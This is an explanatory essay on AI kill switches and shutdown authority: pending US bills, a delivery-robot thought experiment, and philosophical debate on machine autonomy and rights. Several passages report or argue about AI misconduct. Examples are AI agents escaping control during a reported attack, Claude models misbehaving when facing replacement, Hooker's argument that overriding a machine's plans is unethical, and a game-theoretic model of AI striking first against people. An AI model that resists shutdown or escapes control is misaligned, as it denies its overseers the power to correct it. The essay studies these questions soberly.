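| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, and the Secretary of Homeland Security in an emergency | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
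| AI Emergency Button Act | Mainly the developer | The Senate blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody, as it deals with standards | Introduced on 15 September 2026 |

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", covering a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would do this and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure, a sensible requirement when hospitals or power companies depend on a model.

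The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would apply to developers above certain computing power and revenue thresholds. They would have to be able to stop a model producing outputs, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) describes this as a graduated response that starts with slowing or restricting a system and reserves complete shutdown for serious cases. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order such measures after catastrophic incidents.

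According to Perez, this bill is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system, and the only one that would preserve the model and its records when somebody orders a stop. Investigators would need both. But it doesn't cover the servers, the chips or the electricity supply, or specify the order in which to apply the four measures. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described the bill as stalled on 20 September.

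Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require an emergency stop, but would leave control of it mainly with the companies. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, eight days after the Senate blocked the fast-track attempt. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the standards institute NIST develop standards and guidance for controlling AI agents.

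On 18 September 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom issued an executive order directing state bodies to examine how California could persuade or require frontier developers to build emergency shutdowns. He also asked for repeated independent checks that the shutdowns work. On 23 September his office named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Goldman asked who would verify a company's claim that it can shut its model down.

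The order is in force, but it calls for recommendations, which would not bind a developer until the state turned them into a rule. The order itself gives neither the governor nor the four advisers the authority to stop a model.

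## Who ought to be able to intervene, and can the machine object?

Suppose a delivery robot stops across the entrance to a narrow lane, blocking an ambulance from reaching a man at the far end whose heart has stopped. The robot weighs 40 kilograms and its wheels have locked. Its remote operator is busy with another robot, and nobody in the ambulance knows the company's number. A police officer might have general powers over obstructions, but none is present.

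The case is imaginary but close to real ones. Moe and Andrews report in *Make Room for Robots* that Waymo's stalled cars got in the way of emergency crews during the San Francisco power cut. One emergency dispatcher spent nearly an hour on hold trying to find out where the cars were. By April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robots, and over a quarter of them had also reported incidents, including robots that blocked wheelchairs.

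### Five candidates and five tests

The operator, the owner, the developer, a public authority and a bystander might each have the right to stop the robot. The table compares what they know, how fast they can act, what they could lose, whether they are accountable for mistakes and how they could abuse the power.

| | Knows | Speed | Could lose | Answers to | Possible abuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
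| Operator | The robot's condition and route, but perhaps not that an ambulance is waiting | Seconds if free, minutes if busy | A job | The employer | Ignoring outsiders to keep deliveries on time |
| Owner | What the robot is for | Hours, if anyone can find the owner | The robot, and any damages | Courts | Keeping a dangerous robot at work |
| Developer | How the software works, and which other robots share a fault | Minutes to halt a fleet, days to fix it | Sales | Customers and courts | Disabling the robots of a customer in a dispute |
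| Public authority | The emergency, but little about the robot | Seconds for a crew on the spot, weeks for a regulator | Public trust | Courts and voters | Punishing a company that it dislikes |
| Bystander | What is in front of them | Seconds | Very little | Hardly anyone, if they walk away | Pranks and theft |

No candidate does well on every test. The developer knows the robot best but may be in another country and hard to reach, while the people who can act fastest know little about it. How much this matters depends on the intervention, because mistakenly stopping a robot for two minutes does far less damage than mistakenly scrapping it.

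A short calculation makes this more exact. Let *p* be the probability that an intervention is needed, *c* the cost of intervening when it isn't, and *h* the harm of failing to intervene when it is. Intervening has the lower expected cost if

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*).

With some invented figures for the delivery robot, the result is this:

| Intervention | Cost if unnecessary | Harm if needed and nobody does it | Confidence required |
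| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause for two minutes | £10 | £9,990 | 0.1% |
| Shut down until tomorrow | £200 | £600 | 25% |
| Retire | £5,000 | £5,000 | 50% |

A life is worth far more than £9,990, so the first percentage is even lower. Even someone who knows almost nothing about robots can be 0.1 per cent sure that this one should stop. Retiring the robot requires much better evidence, but nobody has to make that decision while the ambulance is waiting.

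### Who may pause, shut down or retire the robot?

Anyone nearby should be able to pause the robot. A paused robot would still be in the ambulance's way, so the pause button should also release the wheels on level ground and let two people push the robot aside. That would make the robot easier to steal, but the company could reduce the temptation by keeping the lid locked and having the robot report its position.

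Pranks are a more ordinary problem. If 30 children a day press the button and each pause lasts two minutes, the robot loses an hour's work. The company could limit the number of pauses, but then the button might not work when the ambulance arrived. It would be better to accept some lost time and give emergency crews a separate way to hold the robot for longer. Even with a button, bystanders may not intervene, just as passengers walked past the man on the escalator.

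The operator should be the one to shut the robot down for the rest of the day, since the operator can check for a dirty sensor or a wrong map. An emergency crew or police officer should also be able to order this, because an operator paid per delivery has a reason to send the robot straight back out. Moe and Andrews recommend measures that would have given the dispatcher in San Francisco someone to call: cities should name a single contact for robot incidents, keep a public register of authorised robots, and set up a standing channel between officials and the emergency services for failures that affect a whole fleet.

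The owner should normally decide when to retire a robot, because it is the owner's property. But an owner who has paid £5,000 for it may be too willing to believe that it is safe. If the robot keeps blocking ambulances, a public authority should be able to take it off the streets permanently after hearing from the owner and developer. The developer's evidence is essential because it can show whether one robot has a loose wire or every robot has the same bad rule, but the developer has a reason to favour the explanation that involves only one robot.

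### Meaningful human control

A person can have a finger on the button and still have little control over what a robot does. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for real control:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
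- Tracing: it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

They adapted these conditions from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons.

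A delivery robot that recognised a siren and backed out of the lane on its own would meet the tracking condition. One that ignored the ambulance until somebody pressed a button would meet it less well, and adding more buttons would not help. Bill Gates made a similar point about AI software when he told Politico that a kill switch is "not enough" without continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

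Tracing leads away from the operator, who was nearest the controls but may not have known about the ambulance. The manager who gave her forty robots to look after is a better candidate, provided the manager understood that she would sometimes be slow to answer.

The account is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. The company has a reason to deliver lunch while it is hot, and the paramedics have a much better reason to want the lane clear. Someone has to judge which reasons are relevant before anyone can say whether the robot is tracking them. That judgment is easy when a man is dying at the end of the lane, but harder when a landlord wants the patrol robot to lock a side door and the tenants want it open.

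### Should the state hold a switch?

The same five candidates appear in the dispute over emergency stops for the most capable AI models. These models are software, but a robot that runs on a remote model would stop working properly if that model were shut off. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the proposed switches, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified.

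The paramedics can answer all of these questions by looking out of the windscreen, but an official who wants to stop a runaway software agent may not be able to answer any of them. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note that the organisation with technical control of a switch may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. They suggest that before giving an order, an official needs to know where the incident is coming from, how to halt it with the least disruption, who controls the mechanism for doing so, and how anyone will check that it worked.

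The main argument for giving the state this power is that developers may have too little to lose from leaving a dangerous model running. Suppose that stopping a model for a day would cost its developer $10 million, and that leaving a dangerous model running would do $90 million of harm. By the formula used for the delivery robot, somebody should stop the model once the probability that it is dangerous passes 10 per cent. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own expected losses are lower if it waits until the probability passes 53 per cent.

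Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would impose fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days during the attack on Hugging Face, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers can also be slow to respond once they have noticed something. OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert (Goryachev, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, 2026).

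Support for the bill crosses party lines. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Republican, joined Lieu in backing a required switch, although both oppose slowing AI development. The bill was still in committee as of 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and to operators that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, so it would cover few food-delivery firms.

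The case against starts in June, when the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everybody. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to turn one of them into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic denied that the problem was that serious. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that nothing on the public record shows which account is right. The government offered no independent review and no way to contest the decision.

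There were also reasons to suspect that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, that the defence secretary celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. CEPA, a think tank, adds that the government had reviewed and cleared one of the models before its launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint.

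Some opponents would leave the switch to companies. Senator John Kennedy, who proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, says that no government should control it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a legal minimum could become a "false baseline of safety" that companies meet but never exceed. An opinion article in CyberScoop warns that compulsory controls might create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit, and that Europeans already fear the American government could shut off American technology at will. The lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen go further in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

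The bill also might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. It exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, and the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

A legal power to stop a model may not work in practice. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly. Officials would first have to find the computers it was running on, and backup generators might keep those running after the power was cut. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the British government rejected a kill-switch amendment this year, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere.

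These are good reasons to doubt that a minister with a button could end every emergency. Voting down the new bill would not remove the risk of abuse, however, because the government stopped Anthropic's models under a law it already had, and it would keep that power, still without published standards. Rozenshtein therefore wants Congress to set standards and a process, and *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) also calls on it to act. A few days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism.

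The five tests support dividing the job between the state and the developer. The state should be able to give the order, since it has less to gain from keeping a model on the market, and the developer should carry it out, since it knows which part to switch off. If orders lapsed after three days unless a court renewed them, a mistaken or spiteful order would do less damage. Military systems are an exception because the state operates them itself. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the government must be able to stop such a system, or return it to an earlier version, without depending on the company that sold it.

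### Hooker's argument for respecting the machine

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that some machines should have a say, a position he has also defended with Tae Wan Kim. He imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it explains that its mechanic found rust in its joints and told it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks an owner who can routinely talk to the robot like this can reasonably treat it as an agent, even if an engineer could predict everything it does.

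His argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent is something whose behaviour we can reasonably explain by reasons it has, as well as by its circuits or brain cells.
2. Whether a reason justifies an action doesn't depend on who has the reason. If it is good enough for the owner, it is good enough for anyone in the same position.
3. Suppose the owner overrides the robot's plans for some reason. The robot could have the same reason to override the owner's plans, so the owner has endorsed that too.
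4. The owner has then decided not to do what the owner decides to do, which is a contradiction.
5. Overriding an agent's plans is therefore unethical.

This applies even if the robot has no feelings. Hooker bases his case on reasons alone, and he doubts that machines as we normally think of them could suffer in a way that creates duties towards them.

He still permits much interference. Pulling a man out of the path of a car he hasn't seen respects his autonomy, because he only planned to cross if the road was clear. The owner may stop unethical behaviour with the least force needed, for example by installing a fix that halts the robot whenever it starts to wreck the furniture. He allows more force if the other party would do the same with the roles reversed, as when a householder ties up a burglar. The owner may also power the robot down for repair, since a robot that takes its duties seriously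 would agree.

But the owner may not shut a well-behaved robot in the closet for the holidays against its will, or throw it away because a newer model has come out. Even a robot that sometimes misbehaves deserves to be repaired rather than thrown away. Hooker acknowledges that this could leave people with a growing number of obsolete machines.

By these rules, the paramedics may push the delivery robot aside. If it is an agent, it presumably planned to deliver lunch as long as nobody died as a result, so they are helping it keep to its plan. The operator may shut it down to clean a sensor, but retiring it to make room for a faster model would be wrong.

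One difficulty is that the owner decides what the robot would have agreed to, and has a strong interest in concluding that it would be happy to be switched off, so implied consent needs some check by a person who doesn't profit from it. Another is that fluent explanations are now easy to produce. A robot that runs on a language model could tell the story about the rust whether or not the rust had anything to do with the dishes.

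Hooker also argues that a truly autonomous machine would never take over, because taking over is unethical and unethical behaviour isn't a real exercise of autonomy. This argument makes such a machine safe by definition, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a particular machine is truly autonomous or merely clever. He concedes that some attempts to build an autonomous machine would produce machines that behave unethically.

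### Never build one, or build it free?

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, would prevent the problem from arising. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) and *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she argues that people should not build machines to which they owe anything. (A moral patient is something to which others owe moral consideration.) Her reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. People design robots, including whatever wants and weaknesses the robots have.
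2. Whether a robot has a claim on anybody is therefore a result of human choices.
3. A robot with such a claim would compete with human beings for care, and its makers could shift their own responsibility onto it.
4. People can have useful robots without this.
5. They should therefore not build robots that have it.

Bryson has also suggested that makers mass-produce robots' bodies and back up their memories, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a burning building. On her view, the paramedics owe the delivery robot nothing, though they may owe its owner an apology for the scratches.

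Hooker and Bryson can agree on what to do, because Hooker claims only that autonomous machines would be the best kind, not that people should try to build them. They disagree about how easily such a machine might come into existence. Bryson's advice works if makers can tell when they are about to create a moral patient. But if being able to give coherent reasons is enough to make a machine a moral patient, somebody may create one by accident while trying to make a robot easier to talk to.

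In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza advise caution about making machines whose moral status is open to serious dispute, a position close to Bryson's. But they argue that if people do make an AI that deserves as much consideration as a human being, its designers should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones they chose for it.

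They are especially worried about machines that sacrifice themselves cheerfully. One example is a conscious space probe whose makers design it to want nothing more than a fatal dive into the sun. It would consent eagerly, but only because they had built in the eagerness, much as the dean did with Beth's love of long hours. Goldstein and Robinson proposed, as a safety measure, a machine whose only goal is to be shut down. That machine would raise the same worry if it were conscious.

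A machine that is free to explore its values might come to reject its off switch as well as its job. Schwitzgebel and Garza limit this freedom to AI with a human-like moral status, so designers need not give it to a lunch robot. The designers of a machine that did have that status would have to give up some control over it or some respect for it.

### Can safety and welfare go together?

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims ask how strong that conflict is in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). They point out that many safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if people used them on humans or animals. Developers confine AI systems, watch them, deceive them in tests, alter their values and shut them down. Long and colleagues conclude that the tension is moderately strong, given a realistic chance that some AI systems will matter morally. They say researchers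 should look for measures that serve both safety and welfare before deciding what to do about the remaining conflicts.

Giving the machine a way to object might be one such measure. If the patrol robot could report that its new orders would leave a fire door locked, its operator would learn something useful. The robot, if it had interests, could object instead of resisting. This doesn't resolve the hard case, where the operator listens, disagrees and decides to shut the robot off.

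Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people should give some AI systems legal rights for the sake of human safety. They have in mind capable systems whose goals conflict with ours, and they don't require the systems to feel anything. While the law lets people switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, it has a reason to act against them first, and people who expect this have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. These payoffs, with the machine's listed first, are an illustration:

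| | People hold back | People strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Machine strikes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

People and AI systems each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer that neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Each side could then profit from trading with the other for years, and would lose that income by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would be much less stable on its own, because people would get nothing in return for respecting it.

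Whether trade is enough depends on what the winner of a conflict could do alone. Suppose that trade is worth 3 to each side in every period, that a successful surprise attack is worth 5 at once, and that the attacker then gets *a* in each later period without the other side. If the relationship would otherwise continue from one period to the next with probability *q*, keeping the peace pays as long as

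*q* ≥ 2 ÷ (5 − *a*).

If *a* is 1, a 50 per cent chance that trade will continue is enough to deter an attack; if *a* is 2, the chance must be 67 per cent. Once *a* reaches 3, the attacker loses nothing by being alone, and no realistic prospect of future trade will deter it. Rights would therefore improve safety most while machines still need people, and least with a machine that could run the whole economy without them.

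Contract rights would also leave most of the earlier answers unchanged, since even people with full legal rights have to make way for ambulances. A machine that could sue might win compensation for an unjustified shutdown, but only if someone could switch it back on.

### How much does a restart undo?

People often argue that pausing a machine can't harm it much because, unlike a dead person, it can be restarted and carry on from where it was. This is convincing for a short pause that preserves everything. Even if the delivery robot had interests, losing two minutes would hardly matter against a man's life, so taking those interests into account still supports giving bystanders the button.

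It is less convincing as the interruption gets longer, because a restart restores only what somebody saved.

| What happens | What survives | What the machine may lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Everything | A little time |
| Shutdown | The software and any saved memories | Unsaved memories, and the task it was doing |
| Retirement with storage | The files, while somebody looks after them | Its body, its work and perhaps any future |
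| Deletion of every copy | Nothing | Everything |

Storage is reversible only while the files, suitable hardware and a willing person all exist. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year of losing one of them for good, the chance that anybody could still restart the machine after 50 years would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. A pause that nobody ends also has the same effect as deletion, even if the person who paused the machine meant well.

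Copies make it harder to judge how serious an intervention is. If 1,000 delivery robots run identical software, wiping one destroys only its memories of its own streets. It isn't clear whether this would be like killing someone or making them forget a week. People who think the machine is its software will consider the loss small, while those who identify the machine with one continuous history will consider it much larger.

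Deleting a robot's software should be harder to authorize than any other intervention. Keeping a copy takes only some disk space and preserves evidence that investigators need. If the software made the robot dangerous, the copy should not be run.

The philosopher Patrick Lin raised the opposite worry in CNN's 2017 report *Killing the immortal*. He said that if conscious AI with rights is possible, people who wait too long to install a kill switch may be unable to regain control of it. His point is a reason to build the switch early, but it doesn't settle when anyone may use it.

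### Oversight now, more autonomy later

Anthropic adopts a version of this compromise in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. The document asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the present period of AI development. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, like a conscientious objector, but it should not lie, sabotage work, try to escape, or resist shutdown or retraining.

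The reasoning is that training is unreliable, so a model might have bad values without knowing it, and people can't yet check its values well enough from outside. If its values are good, little should usually be lost when it defers to people, and if they are bad, oversight may prevent a disaster. Anthropic accepts that the loss could sometimes be real, because a model with good values might defer when it would have been right to resist.

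The constitution treats stopping Claude differently from directing it. If somebody stole the model, or Anthropic's official processes engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive anyone or resist being shut down. A robot built on the same principle would refuse a thief's instruction to break into a house, but would let the thief turn it off.

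In return, Anthropic says it will explain its reasoning to Claude, develop ways for Claude to register disagreement, ask for its views on major decisions affecting it, and aim to give it more autonomy as trust grows. The company is uncertain whether Claude has moral status. It also says it does not treat Claude's agreement with the document as strong evidence that the document is right, since Claude was trained on that document. Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of the space probe shows why this caution is necessary.

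Anthropic made separate promises about retired models in *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025). It will keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The constitution allows for exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it has about future models, but the company doesn't promise to act on them.

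Part of the reason is safety. Anthropic reported that in some tests Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. If a model cares whether it is deleted and believes the promise that it will be stored instead, it has less to gain from resisting. Critics think the company has lost its sense of proportion. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FOX 13 Seattle that Anthropic's staff treat Claude "as if it's a human being".

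The retirement promises require little of Anthropic and would look wise if models turned out to matter morally, so even someone who thinks Domingos is probably right can easily defend them. The promise of more autonomy is harder to assess. The constitution gives no date for it and no test a model would have to pass, and Anthropic, which sells the model's work, would decide when trust had grown enough. An outside body could take part in that decision, as Amodei proposed for decisions to block a model.
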